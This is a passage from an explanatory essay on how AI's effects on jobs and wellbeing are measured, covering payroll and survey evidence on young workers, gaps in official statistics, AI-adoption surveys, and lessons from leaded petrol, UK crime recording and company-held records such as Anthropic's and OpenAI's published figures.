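A boom early in the pandemic also complicates the choice of baseline. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom. The other 17 took the exposed occupations below their relative position in 2018–2019, and almost all of that drop came after November 2022. A return to normal should have stopped at the 2018–2019 level, so the further fall suggests a lasting change, though not necessarily one due to AI.

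Payroll records from one company may also be unrepresentative. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than the average firm, and their employees more often work in exposed occupations. Following the same firms over time leaves out new businesses, which may have hired some of the missing young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey (ACS), a large yearly household survey by the Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed quintile fell behind those in the least exposed by 13.2 points in the payroll data. In the ACS the gap was only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance.

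In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly match, with gaps of 23.1 and 21.3 points. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration, and some of it may come from weighting. The Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration, which altered the weights for 2024. Without weights, the overall ACS gap is 4.7 points instead of 2.2. A revision made for good reasons may therefore have moved the official estimate by 2.5 points, more than the 2.2-point gap it reports.

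The payroll records are confidential, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis, although the researchers publish results by occupation every month. ADP also helps fund the Stanford laboratory where the researchers work. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the latest revision, they acknowledge legitimate doubts about how much of the pattern AI caused and how far it extends beyond ADP's clients. There is strong evidence that hiring of young people in exposed occupations has slowed at these firms, but much weaker evidence about the size of the effect in the whole economy.

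### Studies that agree and disagree

Government records offer some support. Tucker (2026), in the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, used data derived from employers' wage reports and found that industries more exposed to AI hired fewer early-career workers after ChatGPT's release. The pattern appeared across most sectors. Since these records do not come from ADP, the makeup of ADP's client list can't explain the result. But some of Tucker's estimates also show trends shifting around the start of the pandemic, so the baseline is uncertain in both sources.

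France is a useful further comparison because its employment law and its experience of the pandemic were different. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026) reports that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that report using AI intensively and other firms.

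Studies of unemployment are less alarming. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used data up to August 2026 from the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate. They looked at people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. This group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They found no spike, and no significant increase relative to either older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by almost two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

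Employment in exposed occupations can fall without raising unemployment. Suppose that of 100 recent graduates, 60 work in exposed occupations, 34 work in other jobs and 6 are unemployed. A few years later, 49 work in exposed occupations, 45 work in other jobs and 6 are unemployed. Employment in exposed occupations has fallen by 18%, but unemployment has not changed.

Precision also limits what a finding of no significant increase can rule out. If three summer months supplied 3,000 answers from recent graduates, and about 10% were unemployed, the same arithmetic would apply as in the depression survey. Analysts could easily miss a rise of less than about 2.1 points, even if they averaged four earlier summers to get a steadier baseline. The result counts against a sudden crisis for graduates, but a slow decline could continue for several years before this kind of comparison showed it.

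Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. But *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, points out that unemployment has also risen over the past three years among young people without degrees. They are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, so the institute doubts that AI is driving the weakness in the job market. This is good evidence that something other than AI is hurting young workers. AI could still have a smaller additional effect, especially if graduates who can't find office work compete for other jobs and push up unemployment among people without degrees.

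Studies of broader groups tend to find no harm. Eckhardt and Goldschlag's *AI and Jobs* (2025) used five measures of exposure, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite it among the evidence that exposed occupations have not had widespread job losses. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes a study by Johnston and Makridis, with data up to 2024, that found employment gains in more exposed sectors. These results are compatible with the payroll study because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of its sample. If their employment fell by 11% while everyone else's grew by 5%, total employment would still rise by more than 3%.

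Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that controlling for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and falling employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with payroll data, and the link remained. They suspect that the different data sources explain the disagreement. A public record of every worker's age, occupation and employer might settle it.

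### What US official surveys can see

No such record exists. In *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, a brief for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, Beech (2026) reviews the federal sources and concludes that they can't yet show conclusively whether AI is changing the US labour market. The table, based on her review, shows what the main sources offer.

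| Source | What it shows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey | Monthly unemployment by age, race and sex | Reliable detail on single occupations, such as programmers |
| Unemployment insurance claims | Weekly claims for benefits | People who do not qualify or never apply |
| Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics | Each worker's employers and earnings over time | Occupation; the data arrive four to six months late |
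| Current Employment Statistics | Monthly jobs and hourly pay by industry | Age and occupation |
| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey | Monthly openings, hires and separations by industry | Occupation |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | Yearly jobs and pay by occupation | Changes within the year; independent contractors |

The harm that the payroll study describes is visible only in data that record each worker's age, occupation and date of hire. Most official sources lack at least one of these. The Current Population Survey records age and occupation, but when Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat their analysis with it, the groups were too small to distinguish an effect from chance variation.

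The monthly jobs report illustrates the difficulty of attributing job losses to AI. In August 2026, unemployment in professional and related occupations was 3.4%, up from 3.1% a year earlier, while in sales and office occupations it had fallen from 4.5% to 3.7%. Both groups include many jobs that AI could affect. Sellers (2026) points out in *The hidden AI jobs effect in the latest labor statistics* that the government does not ask employers why they cut a position, and that high interest rates or ordinary noise could explain the rise among professionals.

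A larger sample would reveal a slow harm sooner. Doubling the Current Population Survey's sample would cut the wait in the depression example from about nine years to a little over six. The survey last grew in 2001, from 50,000 households to 60,000, according to *Letter Leading Economists Call for More Data on AI and Jobs* (2025), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The economists who signed it want a larger sample and extra questions about entry-level work. *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), proposes adding three monthly questions about AI. The answers would have no baseline from before 2022, but analysts could use them to compare workers who use AI with workers who do not.

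For now, analysts usually have to infer the effect of AI from people's occupations. In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published a classification of occupations by their exposure to AI, which it explains in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). The classification combines five outside measures, three that estimate what AI could do in each occupation and two that use records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. An official product therefore already depends on AI companies' data. BLS ranks the occupations on each measure, takes each occupation's median rank within each of the two types, and uses a clustering program to sort 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure.

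BLS warns against reading the categories as forecasts, because they do not separate AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that 206 occupations fall into the top category. They include customer service representatives, whose employment BLS expects to fall by 5% between 2025 and 2035, and web developers, whose employment it expects to grow by nearly 4%. Those projections assume that technology will advance much as it has before. BLS concedes in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* (2026) that AI may break this pattern, but says it adjusts for new technology only where the evidence is convincing.

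Some of the categories are also out of date. The three theoretical measures reflect what AI could do in mid-2023 or earlier. All five measures rely on O*NET, a government database of what each occupation involves. Beech notes that its entries rest on an average of only 71 observations per occupation, some collected as early as 2006. Errors in classifying workers tend to hide harm. Suppose employment in truly exposed occupations has fallen 10 points behind the rest. If one worker in five in each group belongs in the other, the measured gap would be only 6 points.

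### Counting the firms that use AI

Analysts could rely less on these ratings if they knew which firms had adopted AI. The main official source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau samples 1.2 million businesses a year and asks every two weeks whether they use AI. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% said yes between December 2025 and May 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37% did.

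Other surveys give far higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from late 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI. A household survey run by academics found that 41% of the workforce used generative AI (which produces text and images) at work. A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI.

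These figures partly measure different things. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but employ only 27% of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up under 1% of firms and employ 56%. A survey that counts each firm once therefore mostly describes small businesses. Allen thinks this is probably the main reason for the differences. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weighted the Census Bureau's answers by employment, and the figure rose only from 18% to 32%, still less than half of the executives' 78%. That leaves a large role for question wording, which the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* emphasises, and for who answers. Executives may feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI, and about a tenth of the Census Bureau's respondents say they don't know.

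A change in the wording of a survey question has altered the official trend in AI adoption. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it began asking about use in any business function. Allen reports that adoption rose by 3.9 points (68%) in the year to September, to just under 10%. By December it was about 18%. This apparent jump of some 8 points in three months was twice the growth of the previous year. In manufacturing, the reported rate was 159% higher in the new series than in the old.

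The new question is better because a firm that uses AI for accounts or recruitment may not think of that as producing goods. But measuring a trend across the change in questions requires an estimate of how firms would have answered the new one earlier. The survey also misses the change most likely to affect jobs, because a firm that moves from one chatbot subscription to thousands of AI agents answers yes both times. A second, yearly Census Bureau survey collects more detail, but Beech finds that its questions vary too much between rounds to follow a firm over time.

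The Census Bureau also holds records that connect workers to employers, but Beech reports that the Bureau has not linked them to either survey's answers about AI. Linking them would let researchers see whether a firm that adopted AI then hired fewer 23-year-olds than similar firms that had not. The comparison would still need care, because firms that adopt AI early may already be growing faster or cutting costs, and a firm that expects to adopt AI next year may stop hiring now, before it reports any use of AI.

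## When the party being measured keeps the records

The Census Bureau has nothing to gain or lose from what its linked records would show about AI. Many of the other records relevant to AI's effects belong to the companies that sell it. Those companies can produce a reassuring answer without falsifying anything, because they decide what to count, what to treat as normal and who may see the records.

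Suppose a company suspects that its chatbot makes some people lonely. It can count complaints about loneliness, which few lonely people will make, instead of surveying a random sample of users. It can compare heavy users with light users instead of with people who have never used a chatbot. And it can publish one percentage a year and keep the underlying conversations private. These figures would all be correct but would show little about whether the chatbot makes people lonely.

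Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in the 1970s, holds that the more people use a figure to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. Campbell compared Chicago's election results with its census. Elaborate precautions protected the vote and very few protected the census, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs and power had always depended on the vote, while politicians had made little use of the census until recently.

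Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one of his examples, superiors judged US police departments by the share of crimes the departments solved. Officers could raise that share by not recording a complaint until they had solved the crime, and they were hard to catch because nobody else kept a record of complaints.

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) discusses several defences, including keeping the measure secret, choosing at random what to check, and using several measures at once. Secrecy is of little use to a statistical office, because it has to publish its methods. But it can still check randomly chosen records against a source that the measured party does not control. The public had no such source on lead in petrol for about forty years.

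### Leaded petrol

In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. Petrol containing it went on sale in 1923, and workers at the three plants that made the additive soon began to hallucinate and die. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, reports 13 to 15 known deaths and more than 300 cases of psychosis. The makers suspended sales in May 1925, and the US Surgeon General called a conference.

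Everyone at the conference agreed that the deaths in the plants had to stop. They disagreed about the exhaust, which would expose the whole population to a little lead for many years. Robert Kehoe, a doctor General Motors had hired to investigate the plants, said that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, but that they would not give up such a useful product because of opinions. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) reports that a New York hospital doctor proposed the opposite rule, that leaded petrol should stay off the market until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous.

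The doctor's rule could have blocked almost any new product because, as a defender of lead pointed out in 1975, nobody can prove that a substance is completely harmless. Under Kehoe's rule, missing evidence counted in favour of lead, and the lead industry strongly influenced how much evidence there was.

A committee of seven experts reported in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that wider use might eventually cause chronic diseases "of a less obvious character", and said that the investigation must continue. The Public Health Service nevertheless declined to pay for more research, taking Kehoe's advice that the industry should pay instead. The press treated the committee's finding as a clean bill of health, and sales resumed that summer.

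The industry built Kehoe a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year, which came from the university. He was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. According to Needleman, industry provided virtually all the money for lead research over the next 50 years, and most of it went to Kehoe. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, add that some scientists could not publish their results without the industry's approval. Meanwhile, the lead added to American petrol rose to more than 270,000 tons a year by the early 1970s.

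### The contaminated baseline

Kehoe's comparisons were a bigger problem than his measurements. When he tested workers who handled tetraethyl lead, he used other workers at the same plant as the control group. The controls had lead in their bodies too, and he concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. After critics objected that the plant had contaminated the control group, he tested people in a Mexican farming village. The villagers also had lead in their bodies, but they cooked and ate from pottery that contained it. In his 1960 lecture *The Metabolism of Lead in Man in Health and Disease*, Kehoe still called lead in human tissue inevitable.

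Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), was measuring lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth, but lead from the air and from his chemicals kept contaminating his samples. He built an exceptionally clean laboratory, and then realised that the contamination mattered beyond his own work. Other scientists worked in laboratories with so much lead that they could not have detected how little an uncontaminated sample contained.

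In 1965 Patterson argued that the blood lead level doctors called normal was typical but not natural. Caltech's *Lead*, a summary of his argument from October that year, puts the average American's level at about 0.25 parts per million and the level at which doctors recognised poisoning at 0.5 to 0.8. Patterson estimated that the natural level was about 0.0025, a hundredth of the average. By that estimate, Americans had already undergone a hundredfold increase, and one more doubling would bring them to recognised poisoning. The gap between the average level and poisoning would have been a reasonable margin of safety only if 0.25 were natural.

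Patterson had no uncontaminated people to test, so he inferred the natural level of lead from how common related metals, such as calcium and barium, were in people and their surroundings. Isotopes helped to identify the source of the pollution. Lead from the air in Los Angeles, petrol in San Diego and snow on a remote mountain had the same isotopic make-up, which differed from that of lead deposited on the Pacific floor in prehistoric times. He later found further support in ancient mummies, deep-sea tuna and Greenland ice.

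The increase may have been even larger than Patterson thought. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) cites a pre-industrial blood lead level of 0.016 micrograms per decilitre. Needleman gives the average for American children in 1978 as 15 micrograms per decilitre, more than 900 times as high.

Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper and recommended publishing it, so that Patterson would "display these faults" in public. Representatives of the Ethyl Corporation then visited Patterson and, by his account, tried to buy him out with research money. He refused, and afterwards lost a long-standing contract with the Public Health Service and another with the American Petroleum Institute.

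Kehoe and Patterson both testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1966. Kehoe said that lead in Cincinnati's air had not increased since the 1930s, despite the growth in traffic. Needleman points out that the early samples came disproportionately from industrial sites, and that later rounds included fewer of these sites. This is drifting bias, and it may have been enough to produce the downward trend by itself. Patterson answered with figures from the National Air Sampling Network, which Kehoe did not run, showing that lead in the city's air was increasing.

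### What the national survey added

Patterson had shown that people were contaminated with lead, but not how much their blood lead would fall if petrol contained less lead. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) first health-based limit on lead in petrol, left his studies out of their case for this reason. They also feared that the industry would attack his work in court. The EPA issued the rule in December 1973. A court overturned it in January 1975, and a larger panel of judges restored it in March 1976.

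In the same year, the government began a health survey that happened to test the rule. CDC, the US public health agency, describes it as a probability sample of 27,801 people aged six months to 74 years. The survey included physical examinations and blood tests. The blood tests included lead because Kathryn Mahaffey, a scientist at the Food and Drug Administration, had asked for it.

Between 1976 and 1980, lead used in petrol fell by about 50% and average blood lead fell by 37%, according to the Cry Wolf Project (1983) summary of the published analysis. The industry had long maintained that airborne lead contributed very little to the lead people absorbed. If petrol had supplied 5% of the lead in people's blood, halving the lead in petrol would have lowered the average by only 2.5%. Taken at face value, a fall of 37% implies that petrol supplied about three-quarters. The true share was probably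 lower, because people were also getting less lead from other sources, such as food, but it was clearly not negligible.

In March 1985, sixty years after the Surgeon General's conference, the EPA announced that it would cut the lead in petrol by 90%. *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action* (Wilson, 1985) reports the agency's forecast that this would protect 172,000 children from harm in 1986 alone.

The contamination was therefore recognised by a geochemist working on something else, not through government figures. The survey measured its fall once regulation had begun. Public bodies did not reliably support measurement either. The Public Health Service had left the research to the industry, and the health department opposed the EPA's rule in the early 1970s. Bellinger and Bellinger also blame the slow response on two things: the idea that a disease could do damage without symptoms was new, and most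 poisoned children came from families with little political power.

The survey also showed that few people remained unexposed. Chen and colleagues report that nearly 80% of American children under six had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, and that 99.8% had more than 5. Health authorities now act at 3.5. Bridbord and Hanson say that researchers could not have identified the effects of low levels before the phase-out began, because almost no children had low levels.

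Anyone who starts measuring after nearly everyone has been exposed faces the same difficulty. Suppose using a chatbot for one hour a week does most of the harm to a student's writing, and further hours add little. Researchers comparing students who use one for five hours a week with students who use one for ten would find almost no difference, and might conclude that chatbots are harmless. To detect the harm, they would need a comparison group of students who don't use chatbots at all, and those students may be unusual in other ways.

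Researchers can sometimes recover a lost baseline. *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*, a 2026 study, used preserved hair to trace exposure in Utah's Salt Lake Valley back to the 1910s. Old exam scripts might provide a similar baseline for writing skills. Loneliness leaves no comparable trace, so its only baseline is people's survey answers from the time.

### Unrecorded crime

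Police figures for crime in England and Wales were wrong because the police left out many crimes, not because they chose a misleading baseline. Ministers and the public judged the police by these figures, so the police had a stake in them. By the 2000s, though, there was another source, the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks a sample of people what crimes they have suffered, whether or not they told the police.

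A fall in recorded crime can mean that there is less crime or that the police are recording less of it. If victims report 100,000 crimes a year and the share the police record drops from 90% to 81%, recorded crime falls by 10% although nothing has changed for the victims. A survey of victims would not show this fall, because their answers do not depend on what the police wrote down.

That happened for about a decade, according to Full Fact's *Police crime figures not good enough for National Statistics quality mark* (2014). Sir Andrew Dilnot, chair of the UK Statistics Authority, told MPs on the Public Administration Select Committee that regular audits of the police records had lapsed since 2007–08. In late 2013, serving and former officers told MPs that some forces routinely manipulated their figures. In January 2014, the authority withdrew the "National Statistics" quality mark from police-recorded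 crime but let the crime survey keep it.

No one could tell from the gap between the two sources what had caused it, since the survey might have been wrong, or victims might have become less willing to go to the police. Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC) therefore checked more than 8,000 reports that people had made to the police to see whether each had been recorded as a crime. HMIC's *Victims let down by poor crime-recording* reports that the police failed to record 19% of crimes in the year to October 2013, or more than 800,000 a year.

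Under-recording was greatest for the most harmful crimes. BBC News' *Police fail to record one in five of all crimes* reports that a third of violent crimes and 26% of sexual offences went unrecorded. Officers had also cancelled some crime records. Inspectors reviewed 3,246 of these decisions and found that 664, about a fifth, were wrong. More than 200 of the wrongly cancelled records concerned rapes, according to Public Sector Executive.

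HMIC found no evidence of a systematic cover-up, according to The Independent's *Police failing to record quarter of all sexual offences, says watchdog*. Some officers had described deliberate manipulation, but a heavy workload, poor training and a general preference for good figures could also leave hundreds of thousands of crimes unrecorded without anyone organising it.

Even perfect recording would have left most sexual offences out of the police figures. The survey estimated about ten times as many as the police had on record, according to Full Fact's *Do a quarter of sexual offences go unrecorded?*. If the police failed to record 26% of the offences reported to them, then for every 100 offences in the survey, victims had reported about 13 or 14 and the police had recorded about 10. Poor recording would account for only three or four of the 90 missing offences, and victims had never reported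 the rest. This calculation is rough because the two sources do not cover exactly the same offences, but it shows why an audit of police records could not replace the survey.

Restoring confidence has taken much longer than removing the quality mark. The authority set 16 requirements for getting it back, and Pullinger's *Police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (February 2015) reported good progress on them. Nine years later, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024) found that recording had improved greatly, but the figures were still not accredited. The regulator considered weak oversight by the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police, a significant risk to the quality of the figures. Better recording can also make crime appear to rise. If the police in the example above raised their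 recording rate from 81% back to 90%, recorded crime would rise by 11% with no increase in crime.

An outside source is useful only while somebody maintains it. The regulator's *OSR publishes report on the quality of police recorded crime statistics* notes that the survey was also without accreditation in 2024 because of concerns about its quality. The survey regained accreditation that autumn.

### What AI developers publish

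AI developers hold the full text of what hundreds of millions of people ask for and what they get back, a kind of record that no laboratory or police force has ever had. Some developers publish figures from these records. The best known are Anthropic's Economic Index, which describes the work people do with Claude, and OpenAI's estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of mental distress.

Anthropic started the index in February 2025 with an analysis of about a million conversations. Claude itself sorts the conversations, so that Anthropic's staff don't have to read them. It matches each one to a task in the US government's O*NET database and classifies the user as handing over the task or working through it with Claude. The government chose the list of tasks, but Anthropic chose to divide use into "automation" and "augmentation" and set the rules for telling them apart.

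Its figures are shares of Claude's use. In the first report, 37% of conversations concerned computing and mathematics, but this does not mean that AI did 37% of programmers' work. A share can also move in the opposite direction from the number of conversations. If computing accounts for 37 of 100 conversations one year and 60 of 200 the next, its share falls to 30% even though the number rises.

The choice of which users to count matters at least as much. The first report covered people using Claude's website and app, and classified 43% of conversations as automation. In September 2025 Anthropic added companies that connect Claude to their own software, and 77% of those companies' use was automation. Someone who saw only the first figure would have underestimated how often businesses hand over whole tasks.

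Anthropic publishes its summary data, so outsiders can redo the calculations and look for inconsistencies, but they cannot read the conversations to check whether Claude classified them correctly. The fall in young people's employment in the ADP payroll records is concentrated in occupations where Anthropic's data show more automation, which is some indirect evidence that the categories are meaningful. But this tests the categories only in aggregate, and the pattern could appear even if Claude misclassified many conversations.

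In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates that about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figure for psychosis and mania alone is close to the half a million that commentators often quote for all these signs together.

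OpenAI defined the signs with advice from mental health clinicians and used automated systems to look for them. It warned that the conversations are so rare that small differences in method can change the figures considerably. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 users are planning suicide, and the system detects 80 of them and wrongly flags 70 others. It flags 150 users in total, or 0.15%. It would flag the same number if there were 300 such users and it detected half of them with no false alarms. Without the system's error rates, an outsider can't tell whether the published figure is too high or only half the true rate.

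An update to the detection system could change the figure from one year to the next even if users' health stayed the same. OpenAI also cannot isolate ChatGPT's effect from these records, because they contain only people who use it. Comparing heavy users with light users would repeat Kehoe's mistake at the plant.

None of this suggests that either company's figures are false. Both published them voluntarily, and OpenAI's did not help its reputation. But a company that publishes voluntarily can stop at any time, or change the definition when the figure becomes embarrassing. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes a worse case. In about 1961, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont found that low doses of PFAS, a family of synthetic chemicals, seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to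 catch up. The essay warns that evidence inside AI companies could also stay private for years, though it concedes the comparison is imperfect, because a chemical stays the same while developers constantly change their models.

### Why company records are still needed

A statistical office could not simply replace these figures with its own. If all 27,801 people in the 1976–80 health survey had been weekly ChatGPT users, a rate of 0.15% would have produced about 42 cases, too few to follow a trend or compare age groups. Many of those 42 people might not have told an interviewer. The company can see what all its users wrote at the time.

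Few people could say accurately how many of last month's work tasks they handed over to a chatbot, and fewer could say how that compares with the month before. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses data from Anthropic and Microsoft in its exposure categories because no public body collects anything equivalent. Refusing to use company data would give up the most detailed evidence there is.

The records also have gaps that full access would not fill. They do not show the jobs that employers never advertised, and each company sees only its own users, so it loses track of anyone who switches to another company's chatbot. Company records are most informative when someone can combine them with a survey or employment records that the company does not control.

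### Duties to disclose

In the United States, the main proposal on jobs is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off or hired because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled. The department would publish summaries.

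The question about unfilled vacancies is valuable, since the payroll evidence points to fewer hires rather than more dismissals. But the bill relies on each employer to decide what AI caused. A company that wants to impress investors might blame AI for layoffs caused by falling sales, and one that fears bad publicity might conceal AI's role in its layoffs. If the government later taxed or regulated companies according to their answers, Campbell's law suggests that the answers would become less accurate.

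The European Union has gone further on access. Its Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for these companies' internal data to study risks to society, including harm to mental health. A national regulator vets the applicants, who must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. The companies therefore do not choose who investigates them, whereas the lead industry did for decades.

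The company can still object that it does not have the data, or that handing them over would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The regulator then decides whether to change the request. The European Commission has begun enforcing a related duty to let researchers use data that are already public. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing such access.

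The law was written with social media and search engines in mind, and applying it to chatbots is less straightforward. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. But the duties begin only after the Commission formally designates a service, and at the end of 2025 it was still assessing ChatGPT. Even if the Commission designates the search feature, the duties might not extend to conversations in which nobody used search.

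A right of access is also of limited use if the company never measured what researchers want to know. In *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy*, Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues observe that technology companies sometimes say they do not have a particular kind of information, or choose not to study their own systems. They propose that US agencies should be able to order a company to produce new evidence, for example by running an experiment that shows randomly chosen users different versions of a product. Such an experiment could supply the comparison group that usage records lack. The company would still be running it, so Cohen and colleagues also want the law to let regulators inspect systems on site and test them directly, and to forbid companies from tampering with those tests.

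## Collecting answers from people: refusals, biased samples and AI respondents

A regulator with enough power could order an AI company to run an experiment and hand over the results, but a statistical office usually has to rely on voluntary answers. The Current Population Survey, the source of the US unemployment rate, is voluntary, and so is its UK equivalent, the Labour Force Survey (LFS). Both need people to describe their work and job searches to an interviewer several times in little more than a year, and fewer people are now willing to do so.

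The response rate is the share of eligible households or employers in the sample that complete the survey. *More than Missing Data* (Miller and Pitts, 2026) traces the decline in the Current Population Survey's response rate from 90% in 2013. Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* gives the survey's lowest rate, from November 2025. The figures for US employers come from *Federal Statistics* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). For the UK's Labour Force Survey (LFS), the first two figures come from *The UK's flagship labour force survey may be getting more reliable* (Thomas, 2026), and the latest comes from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS).

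| Survey | Earlier response rate | Recent response rate |
|---|---|---|
| US Current Population Survey (households) | 90% in 2013 | 64% in November 2025 |
| US Current Employment Statistics (employers) | 62% in 2015 | 42% in 2025 |
| UK Labour Force Survey (households) | 47.6% in mid-2013 | 14.6% in 2023; 25.5% in early 2026 |

### What refusals do to a figure

Fewer answers make an estimate less precise. Until April 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) required the household survey to be precise enough that a monthly change of 0.2 percentage points in the unemployment rate would be statistically significant. GAO reports that the threshold is now 0.3 points. According to BLS's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026), each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 twenty years ago, and a net change of fewer than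 50 answers could move the national rate by 0.1 points.

The greater danger is that people who don't answer differ from people who do. Statisticians call the resulting error non-response bias:

bias = share missing × (rate among those who answer − rate among those who do not).

If unemployment is 4% in the households that answer and 5% in the others, the survey reports 4% no matter how many households are missing. The true rate would be 4.13% with 13% missing, as in 2015, and 4.31% with 31% missing, as in 2025, so the published rate would not show the increase. Weighting by age, sex, race and place removes some of this bias. It can't correct for the bias that arises when, among otherwise similar people, those who are out of work refuse more often because they are tired of being asked about it.

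There is little direct evidence of such bias in the US survey. The studies that GAO reviewed found little effect on the unemployment rate, even when response collapsed at the start of the pandemic, but none of them looked at the years after 2021. BLS also cautions that response rates are a poor guide to bias, since losing people at random only makes a survey less precise. However, Miller and Pitts cite a 2021 study by Cai and Baker, which found that people who were unemployed or outside the labour force were more likely to miss later interviews. That would make unemployment look lower than it is.

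The employer survey has a much lower response rate, but once a year BLS corrects its results using unemployment insurance records that cover about 97% of jobs. In February 2026 this correction lowered the count of jobs for March 2025 by 0.5%. BLS has no such benchmark for unemployment. As the economist John Haltiwanger explains in Economic Innovation Group's *US statistical agencies deserve support and funding. They also need to reform*, administrative records can show who has a job, but only a survey can show whether the others are looking for one.

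Interviewers collected no data for October 2025 because of the US government shutdown, and no later survey can fill that gap. Analysts will therefore have no year-earlier figure to compare with October 2026. The overall response rate seemed to return to its earlier trend by February 2026, but Miller and Pitts found that households that had joined the sample before the shutdown were responding more than expected, which masked unusually low response among those that joined afterwards. The last of the earlier households will leave the sample by January 2027.

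### The suspension of the UK's Labour Force Survey

The LFS interviews each household five times, three months apart. During the pandemic interviewers could not visit people's homes, and the response rate fell faster than before. To spare its overstretched interviewers, the ONS also began to record a household as a refusal after two failed rounds in a row, and did not contact it in the next round. Meanwhile it was preparing a replacement, the Transformed Labour Force Survey (TLFS), which people can complete online.

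The LFS dataset shrank from about 84,000 people at the end of 2019 to about 44,000 in July to September 2023. That October the ONS suspended publication of the results and did not resume until February 2024. In the meantime it published estimates based on payroll records and benefit claims. The LFS figures also lost their status as accredited official statistics and had not regained it by the summer of 2026. Police-recorded crime lost the same quality mark, then under a different name, in 2014.

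The ONS has since increased its payments to respondents, added interviewers and drawn a larger sample. By early 2026 the dataset was back to about 80,000 people, and the employment rate estimate was as precise as before the pandemic. But about three-quarters of the households the ONS approaches still don't take part, and although approaching more households restores precision, it doesn't correct any bias this causes.

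Among people who took part in the survey's first interview, those in their twenties made up 11.3% of those who had left by the fifth, but 7.2% of those who answered every time. Unemployed people were also over-represented among those who left. If AI is reducing the number of first jobs, the survey is losing the people whose answers would be most likely to show it.

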